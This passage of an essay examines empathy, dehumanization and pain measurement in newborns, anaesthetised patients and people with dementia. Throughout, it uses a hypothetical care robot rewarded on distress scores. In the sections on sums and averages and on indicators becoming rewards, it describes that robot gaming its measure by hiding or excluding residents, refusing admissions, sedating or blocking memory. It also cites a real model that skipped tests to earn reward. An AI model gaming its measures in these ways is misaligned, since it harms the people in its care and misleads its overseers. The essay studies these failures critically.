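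*Their pain gives us pleasure*, a set of five experiments on rival groups, found that people put into directly competing teams felt less empathy for the other side and some pleasure at its misfortunes, including those unrelated to the competition. This shows that rivalry can reverse sympathy, but not that people come to see sufferers as enemies in order to feel better, which is the more interesting part of Byrnes's claim.

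If ignoring people is rewarding, the real puzzle for Byrnes is "why this ignorance-is-bliss problem happens less than 100% of the time". Part of his answer is that people also enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion, a separate reward he calls Approval Reward. He adds that anxiety pulls attention back to its cause, and that love and a general interest in other people may also keep us looking. A robot with only the distress score would have none of these motives.

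### Choosing not to empathise

Byrnes's account predicts that people will avoid empathy when it hurts. The psychologist Jamil Zaki had already made a similar proposal in *Empathy* (2014), arguing that people approach or avoid others' feelings depending on what they expect to gain or lose. He names three reasons for avoidance: the suffering itself, the money or other resources that helping can take, and the need to compete. Pleasant feelings, closeness to others and the wish to look good motivate people to approach. People act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter, where to direct their attention and how to interpret what they see.

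In the online magazine Edge, Zaki gives the example of a telethon about people in need. You might skip it because the stories would upset you, or because you are short of money and would feel guilty about not donating. In the second case, you avoid empathy before it starts because of what it would make you do. *Empathy at the Gates* cites earlier evidence that people avoid empathy when helping would demand too much of them.

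Laboratory studies of empathy avoidance often have participants choose between two decks of cards. The task for one deck is to share the feelings of a person in a photograph, and the task for the other is to describe the person's appearance. *Motivational effects on empathic choices* reports seven experiments with a total of 1,348 people, who reliably tended to avoid the empathy deck.

But people may avoid the empathy deck more to save effort than to protect themselves. Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, gave 296 Americans the choice between empathising and describing. They chose empathy 34% of the time when the photograph showed one person and 53% of the time when it showed a group. The photographs mostly showed neutral faces, and participants reported little distress on either deck. They rated empathising with one person as harder work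 than describing one, at 3.56 against 2.74 on a five-point scale, but the ratings for groups were nearly equal, at 3.46 and 3.30. Participants may have picked the easier task, in which case their choices are little evidence of what people do when a face is in agony.

A better test would involve real suffering and a reason to avoid it. Cameron and Payne (2011) tried this in *Escaping Affect* by studying the "collapse of compassion", the tendency to feel less for many victims than for one. One explanation is that large numbers don't trigger much emotion. Cameron and Payne thought instead that people expect a crowd's needs to overwhelm them, and suppress their feelings in advance.

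In one experiment, 120 people read about either one child or eight children in Darfur. Some knew they would later have to say how much they would donate, while the others expected only to rate their feelings. Those who expected the donation question felt less compassion for eight children than for one, and the others felt more. This looks like good evidence that people were motivated to limit their compassion, since the children were the same and only the expectation of being asked for money differed.

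Cameron and Payne's best-known result now gives little support to the idea that people suppress their feelings to avoid paying. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one whether or not they expected a request for money, and seeing eight also lowered their mood more than seeing one. The paper notes that one of the nine questions in the original compassion scale asked whether it was appropriate to give money, so even people who were not expecting a request may have thought about donating. The replication did not cover Cameron and Payne's two other experiments.

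People sometimes turn away from others' feelings, partly because engaging with them takes effort. Byrnes's account requires that they do it to escape sympathetic pain, but there is less evidence for this than the idea's popularity suggests.

### Moral disengagement and two kinds of dehumanization

People can also keep looking at suffering but stop being troubled by it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms by which people do harm without feeling bad about it. They tell themselves the harm serves a good cause, give it a mild name, or compare it with something worse. They say they were following orders, or that everybody took part. They may also ignore or play down the consequences, blame the victim, or dehumanize the victim.

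Only some of these correspond to links in the robot's chain. Playing down the consequences lowers the estimate of suffering, and dehumanizing the victim narrows the scope of whose suffering counts. Citing a good cause or giving the act a mild name changes how the person judges the act, but doesn't change the estimate or the scope. The robot would have no use for those two, because its reward doesn't include a judgement of its own conduct.

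Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested two of the mechanisms in 1975. Students set the strength of electric shocks for groups of people who made poor decisions, though nobody received any shocks. Some students overheard the experimenters describe a group as perceptive and understanding, and others heard the group described as an animalistic, rotten bunch. The students gave the strongest shocks to the "animalistic" groups, and they gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the level than when each set it alone. But calling people "rotten" also insults them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the students punished people they saw as less human or people they disliked.

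Later research divides dehumanization more finely. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) describes the two forms that the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished. Animalistic dehumanization likens people to animals and denies them what seems unique to humans, such as rationality, refinement and maturity. Mechanistic dehumanization likens them to objects or machines and denies them emotion, warmth and depth.

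Mechanistic dehumanisation is more dangerous for an empathy signal than the animalistic form, because it denies the feelings that the signal is supposed to track. People still flinch when a dog yelps, but somebody who sees a resident as a broken mechanism has no reason to look for pain in her. The animalistic form is also a poor guide in a dementia ward, where a resident may really have lost much of her capacity to reason. Vaes and colleagues make a similar point about children and people with intellectual impairments. A carer who speaks more simply to them recognises their humanity by adapting to them.

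*Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) tested both forms in six preregistered studies. It confirmed an earlier finding that people recommend harsher punishment for criminals to whom they attribute fewer human traits. But most of the human traits on the standard lists are desirable. When the researchers accounted for desirability, seeing criminals as having undesirable traits predicted punishment, and seeing them as less human did not. People apparently wanted to punish criminals because they thought them bad, which has little to do with narrowing who counts.

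### Do cruel people see their victims as human?

That result is part of a wider criticism of the whole idea. On this view, cruelty often depends on understanding the victim's mind accurately. The psychologist Harriet Over points out that propagandists often call their targets enemies, criminals or traitors, terms that apply only to humans. The philosopher Kate Manne argues in *Down Girl* (2017) that misogynists do see women as people, and punish them for withholding the care and admiration they think women owe men. In a *New Yorker* essay of the same year, the psychologist Paul Bloom observes that humiliating someone makes sense only if you believe they can feel humiliated.

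One reply is that dehumanization comes after the harm, as a way for people to live with what they or their group have done. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) looked for this in three preregistered studies, reported in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* In the first, 252 British residents read about life in Lagos. Some read that climate change was harming people there and that Britons shared the blame, some read that oil companies were responsible for the harm, and some read nothing about harm. All of them then rated how strongly people in Lagos typically feel sixteen emotions, half of which people tend to think of as uniquely human, such as hope and shame, and half of which we share with other animals, such as joy and fear.

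In this study and two others, one of them about garment workers, readers who felt responsible did not attribute less hope and shame to the victims. They should have done so if guilt leads people to deny their victims' humanity. Readers who learned of the harm instead thought that its victims felt worse. Brennan and colleagues also note that two influential earlier papers reporting such denial relied partly on small samples and on results that missed statistical significance. But reading for a few minutes about distant harm is much milder than having killed a neighbour, so the studies provide little evidence about people who have taken part in atrocities.

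Vaes and colleagues offer a different defence. They think dehumanization is a matter of degree, so a person can recognise somebody as human and still attribute less of a mind to them. In four experiments they recorded the brain's electrical activity while people sorted human faces from doll-like ones. About 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, the brain already distinguished people from dolls, equally well for the participants' own group and for others. In almost all the experiments, a later response, which usually comes between 250 and 500 milliseconds, separated people from dolls less sharply when the faces belonged to another group. The researchers conclude that we first detect a mind and then decide how much of one to attribute. The recordings can't show how the participants would have treated anybody.

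*Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022) offers evidence for both sides. It analysed the words for mental states that Nazi propagandists used about Jews from 1927 to 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, the propagandists described Jews as less and less able to feel. Once the killing had begun, they described them as more able to plan and intend. In the formula for sympathy, denying that people can feel lowers the estimate of their suffering, which removes a reason to spare them. Crediting them with plots makes them look like a threat, which turns the weight on their suffering negative.

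The critics are probably right that much cruelty needs no dehumanization, but their point does not extend to neglect. Brennan and colleagues describe a study of Hurricane Katrina in which people who attributed less grief and sorrow to survivors were also less willing to help them. It is possible to disregard a person without wanting her to suffer, and a machine that did so would be neglectful rather than cruel.

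### Sums, averages and fixed lists

Whether a machine gains by leaving somebody out depends on how its reward combines people's distress scores. Suppose the robot looks after four residents. Three are slightly uncomfortable and score 2 each. The fourth has the broken hip and scores 8, which treatment would lower to 1. The designers might set the reward to minus the total score of everyone the software currently detects as a person, or to minus the average. Or they might use minus the total for a fixed list of names, and keep a resident's last score whenever the software loses track of her.

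| What the robot does | Sum | Average | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14 | −3.5 | −14 |
| Gets the hip treated | −7 | −1.75 | −7 |
| Stops detecting her as a person | −6 | −2 | −14 |
| Stops detecting one of the others | −12 | −4 | −14 |

When the robot is penalized by the sum of the residents' scores, it does better by leaving the injured resident out of the sum than by treating her, because she would still add a point after treatment. It also gains by leaving out anyone else whose score is above zero, so it would do best with no residents in the sum at all.

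The average removes that incentive for comfortable residents, since losing one of them makes the average worse, but keeps it for anyone worse off than the rest. In this example, treating the injured resident still scores better than dropping her, but only because treatment would leave her more comfortable than her neighbours. If it could bring her score down only to 4, the average would be −2.5, and dropping her would again be better, at −2. More generally, if the others average $m$ and treatment would leave her at $t$, the robot scores better by treating her only when $t < m$. Treatment often can't achieve that for people with chronic or incurable pain. The American homes that recorded false diagnoses of schizophrenia were gaming a figure of this kind, a percentage of the residents who still counted.

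The robot could drop someone from the count without access to its own code. It could pull a blanket over her face so that the software finds no face to score, or wheel her chair out of the camera's view. If it had any say in admissions, it could also keep people out. It would have a reason to refuse anyone in distress if it were scored on the sum, and anyone more distressed than the current residents if it were scored on the average. A resident's death removes her score just as reclassification does. Rewarding the robot for improvement instead of for low scores wouldn't help, because removing someone who scored 8 would look like an eight-point improvement.

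A fixed list prevents all of this only if it has a good rule for missing scores. If the software enters a zero for anyone it can't find, the result is the same as with the sum. If it keeps the last score, the robot can sedate the resident until she scores 1 and then never look at her again. Designers could instead enter the worst possible score, say 10, which would penalize the robot for losing sight of her. But this would also penalize it when she went to hospital for a broken hip, and give it a reason to follow residents into the bathroom. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, since new residents don't count until they are added.

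The system can also narrow its scope gradually. If it learns a weight for each resident, as the formula for sympathy allows, then every cut of 0.1 in the injured woman's weight gains it 0.8 points. No single cut would look like excluding her, and an engineer who checked only whether she was still on the list would miss the change.

There is no well-documented case of a trained system dropping a suffering person from its scope to raise its reward, but few systems have been able to do this. Yoshida and Man's Possessor had one Partner, Bussmann and colleagues' robot shared its grid with one cat, and RLVER's chatbot talked to one simulated user at a time. None of them could change who counted, so the absence of cases is weak evidence about what a system that could would learn.

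Something similar has happened in programming, with tests instead of people. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a model that earned reward in training when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to send a signal that made the testing software skip them. The code was still faulty, but the tests that would have exposed the faults no longer counted. This was much easier than it would be for a care robot, since the model could remove the tests with a line or two of code.

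## Assessing suffering when outward signs are unreliable

A robot that kept every resident in view and on its list would still have to judge their pain from outward signs. Doctors face the same problem with newborns, anaesthetised patients, and people with severe brain injuries or dementia. In some known cases these signs were misleading, and doctors have tried measuring other things instead.

### Sugar before a heel prick

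Nurses often give newborns a little sugar solution before taking blood from the heel, and babies who get it tend to cry and grimace less. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* (Moultrie, Slater and Hartley, 2017) cites a review of 74 studies, with more than 7,000 infants, which found the sugar effective for short procedures. But studies of this kind mostly score babies' faces, crying and heart rate, so however many babies they include, they can't show whether sugar reduces pain or only the signs of it.

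In 2010 Rebeccah Slater and her colleagues also measured brain activity. They randomly assigned 59 newborns to receive half a millilitre of sucrose solution or sterile water two minutes before a heel prick that the babies needed anyway. Neither the parents nor the researchers knew which babies got the sucrose. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical response to the prick, and sensors on the leg recorded the reflex that pulls the foot away. The main analysis covered 44 babies.

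| Measure | Sucrose | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Average observed pain score | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Babies whose expression did not change | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
| Average pain-related brain activity | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The difference in brain activity was well within what chance could produce, and the leg reflex did not differ clearly either. Slater's team concluded that lower scores after sucrose should not count as evidence of pain relief. If they are right, sucrose may make a baby look less distressed without relieving the pain, much as the robot's sedative does with the resident.

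Critics thought the trial was too small to support this. The 95% confidence intervals for brain activity ran from 0.04 to 0.16 with sucrose and from 0.04 to 0.12 with water, so sucrose could have halved the signal without the trial detecting it. HealthDay reports that commentators in *The Lancet* gave the trial only a one-in-three chance of finding a medium-sized effect. They also thought it had recorded too small an area of the brain for too short a time, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog.

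It is also unclear what the brain signal represents. *Nociception and the neonatal brain* (Gursul, Hartley and Slater, 2019) reports that the signal grows with the strength of the painful stimulus and does not occur in response to sounds, flashes or ordinary touch. Numbing the skin with a local anaesthetic reduces it. The signal is therefore good evidence that painful input has reached the brain. But how unpleasant the pain is may depend on other brain areas, and *Trial of Repeated Analgesia with Kangaroo Mother Care (TRAKC Trial)* suggests that sucrose probably changes the unpleasantness but not the sensory signal. If so, the babies did suffer less, and their facial expressions were better evidence of this than the brain recordings.

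Some other brain studies found that sugar made no difference to pain-related activity, while others found that sugar weakened it. Gursul and colleagues trust the 2010 result more because it isolated the part of the response specific to pain, though one of them, Slater, also worked on the 2010 study. A physician argues on the blog First10EM that sucrose doesn't reduce pain in anyone old enough to report it, but newborns may respond differently.

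Even sucrose's effect on behaviour is doubtful in babies born at term. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, a 2026 overview, estimates that it lowers their pain score by 0.87 points 30 seconds after a heel prick, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. In 2010 Practical Ethics argued for continuing to give sucrose because untreated pain was a greater known danger to babies than sugar. That was reasonable under uncertainty, provided that nobody took a calm face as a reason to stop looking for better pain relief.

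### Paralysed but awake

Anaesthetists often give a muscle relaxant so they can pass a breathing tube or keep the patient still. If the anaesthetic is too weak, a patient given the relaxant may feel the operation but be unable to show it.

Cook and Pandit's *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project* (NAP5) compares patients' reports of awareness during general anaesthesia with about 2.8 million general anaesthetics in the UK. Patients reported awareness in about 1 in 19,600 anaesthetics overall, 1 in 8,200 with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 135,900 without one. A likely reason for the seventeenfold difference is that patients who can move will twitch or grimace when the anaesthetic gets too light, and the anaesthetist treats this visible distress as a warning and deepens the anaesthetic.

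Another method, the isolated forearm technique, finds much more awareness. Before giving the relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of that hand, so the patient can still squeeze on request. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017) reported that 12 of 260 patients (4.6%) squeezed on request shortly after the breathing tube went in. Five of them squeezed again to say that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

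In a later study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, 11% responded to commands under general anaesthesia. About half of those who responded signalled pain, and nobody remembered the commands, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point.

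The 4.6% rate is about 900 times the overall rate in NAP5, mainly because NAP5 could count only patients who remembered being aware and told someone. Studies that ask every patient directly after surgery find awareness in about 1 in 600, which is also far more than NAP5 found. Cook and Pandit suggest that so few of these patients come forward because the experience may have been either too trivial to mention or too traumatic to talk about. Some patients in NAP5 had avoided anything connected with the experience for decades.

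Anaesthetics can also erase the memory of what a patient felt. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes mice that lacked one type of receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated them as much as it did normal mice but did not impair their memory. Sedation and forgetting are therefore partly separate effects, and a patient who remembers nothing may still have felt something.

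The timing of the test also affects how often patients respond. The two forearm studies tested patients just after the breathing tube went in, which is a strong stimulus, and sometimes after the first dose of anaesthetic had begun to wear off. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously up to that point responded less often.

Researchers also dispute what a squeeze means. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that forearm patients rarely move on their own to raise the alarm. By contrast, patients without a relaxant sometimes move when the surgeon cuts, but none of 300 tested in two trials moved on request. He suggests that paralysis itself rouses the brain, which sends a signal to move but gets no feedback that the body has moved. If so, the forearm results would not apply to patients without a relaxant.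 His theory fits the pattern but still needs direct tests. Some of the squeezes may also not have been responses to the command. In the study of younger patients, 13 people moved after a command but not after a nonsense sentence, and four did the opposite.

*Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, a review, finds no evidence that awareness harms patients psychologically if they forget it. This is reassuring about their later welfare, but a patient who squeezed twice may still have been suffering at the time.

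Brain monitors don't fully solve the problem. Many anaesthetists use a device that converts the brain's electrical activity into a number, and guidance treats readings of 55 to 60 as suitable for surgery. Pandit cites experiments in which fully awake volunteers received only a muscle relaxant, and their readings fell as low as 44. One likely reason is that the device also picks up electrical activity from muscles. The drug both stopped the volunteers moving and lowered their readings, so checking both signs would have made an observer more confident in the wrong conclusion that they were unconscious.

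### Answering from inside a scanner

A severe brain injury can leave someone able to understand a request to move but unable to carry it out. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the first known case, a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. In 2006 Adrian Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Brain scans showed a different pattern of activity for each request, similar to the patterns in healthy volunteers.

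Some patients who show no response to commands at the bedside still show brain responses to them, which doctors call cognitive motor dissociation. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Yelena Bodien and her colleagues looked for it in 353 adults at six centres, using a scanner, scalp electrodes or both. They found it in 60 (25%) of the 241 who showed no response to commands at the bedside.

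The tests also missed most of another 112 patients who could visibly follow commands: only 43 (38%) showed the expected brain response. If the tests missed the same share of unresponsive patients who could follow commands, and never gave a false alarm, about 65% of the unresponsive group could follow commands. Neither assumption is safe, and Bodien's team tested the patients available, who may not be typical. But the low detection rate makes a negative scan weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

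A positive result is more informative. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow a command from those whose brains only process speech, which can happen without any sign of awareness. But imagining tennis on request doesn't show whether a patient is in pain. To find that out, doctors have to ask the patient and read the answer from a brain scan. In 2012 Owen's team did this with Scott Routley, a Canadian who had seemed vegetative for more than a decade, and his brain activity indicated that he was not in pain.

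### Scoring pain in people who cannot describe it

Few nursing homes have a brain scanner, and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to follow the instructions for a scan, so staff rely on observational scales instead. One of the most widely used, PAINAD, covers breathing, moaning or crying, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled. Each item is scored from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 10. Liu and Lai (2014), in *Implementation of observational pain management protocol to improve pain management*, treat 2 or 3 as mild pain and 4 or more as at least moderate pain. They also warn that none of the behaviours on such scales is unique to pain. A frightened or lonely resident could therefore score 6 without being in pain.

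MOBID-2 tests for pain that appears only when the resident moves. In *Pharmacological Treatment of Pain and Agitation in Severe Dementia*, Scuteri, Contrada and colleagues (2022) describe how a nurse guides the resident through movements such as opening and closing a hand, watches for pain noises, grimaces and attempts to resist, and estimates the pain from 0 to 10. The second half of the test covers pain from the internal organs, head and skin, based on what the nurse has seen over several days. A resident whose broken hip hurts only when she moves could look comfortable in her chair and still score highly.

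Researchers validate these scales by checking whether raters agree and whether scores stay stable, match other pain measures, and fall after treatment. For the Italian MOBID-2, agreement was 0.78 between raters and 0.90 between repeated tests, where 1 is perfect. These are good results, but two nurses could agree on a score because both mistook a fear of being moved for pain.

Self-report remains the usual standard for people who can give it. Resnick, Galik and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT*, follow the common advice to ask residents about their pain first and add an observational scale once dementia is moderate. Their trial, due to finish in December 2027, will also test whether the PAINAD scale measures pain equally well in men and women and in Black and white residents.

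Software that estimates pain from faces usually learns from human ratings or from scores on pain scales. If raters tend to overlook pain in one group, the software will learn to miss it too. Training it on more video scored the same way would bring its predictions closer to the raters' scores, including the wrong ones.

Using brain activity instead of facial expressions changes the labels but doesn't remove the difficulty of assessing suffering. *Machine learning classification of EEG responses to pain-related vs non-pain-related stimulus* trains software on recordings from premature babies. The paper labels one second of brain activity as painful because it comes right after a heel prick, and another second as not painful. The label is the same whether a baby feels the prick intensely or barely minds it, so the software learns to detect that a prick has just happened.

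### Animals that go quiet when watched

Animals can't report pain either, and some appear to hide it. Rabbits recovering from orthopaedic surgery show fewer signs of pain when a person is watching than when only a camera is recording. The usual explanation is that rabbits are prey, and one that looks weak attracts predators.

Researchers have developed grimace scales for rabbits, mice and several other species. The first, published for mice in 2010, scores each of five features from 0 to 2: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, and the positions of the ears and whiskers. Its developers checked it partly by showing that painkillers lowered the scores. The scales are useful because faces may reveal pain that an animal's general behaviour conceals, but the scores can be affected by who is present. A 2014 study found that mice grimaced less when a man was in the room. The researchers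 concluded that his smell had stressed the mice, and that the stress had reduced their pain, not just their grimacing.

An observer can suppress the signs of pain, the pain itself, or both. A resident who feared her robot might also go quiet whenever it came in, and the robot would record her silence as an improvement.

### Checks that a sedative would fail

Doctors can learn more by combining signs that fail for different reasons. In a hypothetical example, checking a patient's facial expression misses pain 20% of the time, and so does checking whether she resists being moved. If the misses are unrelated, both checks will miss pain in only 4% of cases ($0.2 \times 0.2$). But if the patient has had a sedative that dulls both reactions, both checks are likely to miss her pain, so the second adds very little. Measuring brain activity might help, since Gursul and colleagues report that sedated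 babies can show a brain response to painful procedures even when they hardly react outwardly.

Another check is to remove the suspected cause and see what changes. Suppose a doctor numbs the nerves around the resident's broken hip. If the resident stops grimacing but stays alert and still objects to a cold flannel on her face, the hip was probably causing the grimaces. A sedative might also stop the grimaces, but it would dull her reaction to the flannel as well. Similarly, the local anaesthetic in the infant studies acts on the skin, so it can't have reduced the brain signal by making the whole baby less responsive.

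The effects of a painkiller are harder to interpret, because some painkillers also sedate. Scuteri and colleagues plan to measure pain and agitation before and after eight weeks of treatment, and to time residents who can walk as they get up from a chair and cover three metres. Pain relief should make walking easier, whereas sedation should slow it. Stopping the treatment is also informative, as in the Norwegian trial, where agitation then returned.

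Liu and Lai's protocol applies this reasoning in steps. Staff score the resident's pain, look for an injury or illness that could explain the score, ask her simple yes-or-no questions, and talk to people who know her. They then treat the pain, score her again, and change the treatment if the behaviour continues. If nothing points to pain, they look for another unmet need. When staff used an early version with 30 residents for eight weeks, treatment clearly increased, with the average score for pain medication rising from 10.0 to 23.4, but the average pain score fell only from 2.87 to 2.57, which could have been chance.

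The last check is to ask people afterwards, if they recover the ability to answer. This should happen quickly, because they may forget what they experienced. *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia* describes a study in which researchers played sounds to anaesthetised volunteers, then immediately woke them and asked what they had been experiencing. This check is impossible for a resident whose dementia will only get worse. The best substitute for her is evidence from people with similar injuries who can still describe their pain.

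### When an indicator becomes the reward

All these methods were designed for settings where nobody gains by making the indicator look good. That is no longer the case when a system is rewarded for a better reading, as the theorems about proxies suggest. The table gives hypothetical ways a care robot could game each method.

| Indicator | How the robot could improve it without relieving pain |
|---|---|
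| Face and voice | Give a sedative or a muscle relaxant |
| Guided movement | Move the painful hip as little as possible |
| Brain response to a painful stimulus | Find a drug that weakens the recorded signal but not the feeling |
| Squeezing a hand on request | Ask when the patient is least able to answer |
| Improvement after a painkiller | Choose one that also sedates |
| Later report | Give a drug that blocks memory |

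Combining the indicators makes gaming harder, because the robot has to find an action that improves all of them, but one such action is enough. Suppose the robot has 100 ways to respond to a distressed resident, and a combined test classifies 96 of them correctly. If the robot picked at random, the test would be wrong 4% of the time. But if one of the four misclassified responses is also the quickest way to a good score, training will favour it. The test could then be wrong nearly every time, even though a validation study done before training would have shown 96% accuracy.

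A robot that can't give drugs can't use most of the tricks in the table, and a brain signal is harder to influence by accident than a facial expression. An indicator can also fail without deception. Liu and Lai's full trial planned to count greater use of pain treatment as an improvement, which makes sense in homes that undertreat pain. Rewarding a robot for the same thing would also reward it for treating residents who were not in pain.

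### Reports from AI systems

An AI system's own answers are unusually weak evidence about whether it suffers. A language model learns from people who wrote about pain and fear, so it can describe both convincingly whether or not it feels anything. Developers could also reward a model for saying that it is content, or for denying that it has feelings, which could change its answers without changing what, if anything, it feels. Carers can pressure a resident to say that she is fine, but developers have more control because they can retrain a model until it gives the same answer every time.

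The philosopher Robert Long and the AI researcher Ethan Perez have proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, then testing whether this makes their answers to harder questions, such as those about feelings, more consistent and informative. Researchers can also change something inside a model and see whether its reports change. In 2025 Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into its models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Some of its reports therefore depended on its internal state, but detecting an inserted concept is very different from reporting pain.

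## Rewarding what people would want if they were informed

Even with better pain measurements, a care robot's reward still depends on how a resident seems to be doing. An alternative is to base the reward on her informed preference, meaning what she would want for herself if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The robot would then receive reward for acting on that preference, regardless of what she says or shows now.

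This standard rules out the crudest ways of reducing visible distress without helping the person. Few people who knew they had a broken hip would want to be secretly sedated instead of treated, and few would want a chatbot to flatter them into prolonging a quarrel. The standard still allows calming when it helps. For example, a dying patient whose pain resists every other treatment might well choose sedation.

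In the nursing home, the robot lost 200 points over an hour if it called the nurse and 130 if it gave a sedative that quieted the resident without relieving her pain. An informed resident would count the pain itself, at 8 points a minute for the whole hour. By her count, the sedative would lose 480 points, so she would choose the nurse, but she is hypothetical and nobody can ask her.

### The ideal adviser

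Philosophers developed the idea to explain what makes something good for a person. People often want things that turn out badly for them, which is a problem for the simplest answer, that whatever a person wants is good for her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible.

The economist John Harsanyi concluded that only a person's true preferences should count. According to an essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, he defined these as the preferences someone would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi also thought society should ignore preferences that come from ill will, such as sadism and envy, however well informed they are.

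Becoming informed can also remove a person's desire for something that would benefit them now. In the LessWrong essay's example, a woman who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, what is good for a person is what their informed self would want them to want in their actual position. The informed self has complete and vivid knowledge of the person and their situation, and makes no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, so his informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead.

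Metapsychology's review of Railton's *Facts, Values, and Norms* adds that facts about the real A determine what A+ would want. In Lonnie's case, these include how his body reacts to milk. If so, a machine trying to work out a person's informed preferences can at least learn about these facts, even though it can never observe A+.

### Good feelings and low expectations

Informed people may want things other than good feelings. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

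If he is right, a reward based on informed preferences would rule out putting electrodes in everyone's pleasure centres, which a reward based on feelings would favour. It would also rule out killing everyone painlessly, which Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, expect a very powerful machine would do if told only to minimise human suffering.

People's refusal to plug in is weaker evidence than it looks. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine they were already living in such a machine, and many chose to stay. Some of the resistance may therefore come from attachment to the life people already have. A hedonist can also reply that people may be wrong about what is good for them even when they know all the facts.

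Current preferences have the opposite problem when people have learned to want very little. The social theorist Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He contrasted them with deliberate attempts, such as a Stoic's, to want what one can have.

The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although Sen considered widows the more deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who lacked reliable clean water. They saw nothing wrong with their situation until a government programme taught them otherwise.

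A care robot that leaves whenever the resident moans could produce the same effect. She might first learn not to ask for company when she is in pain, and after some months she might stop wanting it.

Information changed the minds of the women in Andhra Pradesh, but it won't always be enough. A widow may know exactly how ill she is and still believe that she has no claim to treatment. The adviser's designers would have to undo the effects of deprivation as well as ignorance, so they would have to decide which changes in a person count as damage. Many people who become disabled report good lives, and it would be arrogant to assume that all of them have just talked themselves out of wanting what they can't have.

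Nussbaum's answer is a list of capabilities, such as bodily health, that everyone should have regardless of what they have learned to want. Using the list protects people with low expectations, but it means giving up the idea that a person's own preferences determine what is good for her.

### Can one adviser judge every life?

Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. He thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent years as a travelling journalist can't then find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, unaware that other ways of life exist.

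Sobel considers letting the adviser live each life in turn, erasing her memory after each one and restoring all her memories at the end. But remembering a life from a different outlook may be very unlike living it, and getting all the memories back at once might drive her mad. He also points out that people change, so an adviser based on a woman at thirty may disagree with one based on her at eighty.

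His last objection is the most worrying for a nursing home. An adviser who has known near-perfect lives might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as people sometimes think they would be after a severe brain injury. A brilliant adviser who was horrified by dementia might undervalue the life the resident has now.

According to a review by Norlin (1995), the philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser transformed by so much knowledge might care about quite different things, and then it would be unclear why the actual person should listen. Rosati also objected that these theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't help her decide what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are among a person's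 motives, so the adviser can take them into account.

The LessWrong essay by crazy88 suggests simulating many versions of the person instead of one adviser who has lived every life. The versions would start from different ages, develop in different ways, and then vote and bargain. This deals with disagreement between advisers, and nobody has to lose her memory, but the voters might still look down on ordinary lives. Somebody also has to choose the voters, and if most of the possible versions had gone mad, a random choice would produce mostly mad voters.

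The essay also distinguishes a definition of a person's good, which has to be right in every case, from a method for finding it out, which only has to be accurate enough. Asking what an informed person would want can therefore still work as a method for the resident with the broken hip, even if it fails as a definition. The objections are strongest for choices between whole ways of life, such as whether to leave a religious community, and hardly any version of the resident would choose to leave the fracture untreated while a sedative kept her quiet.

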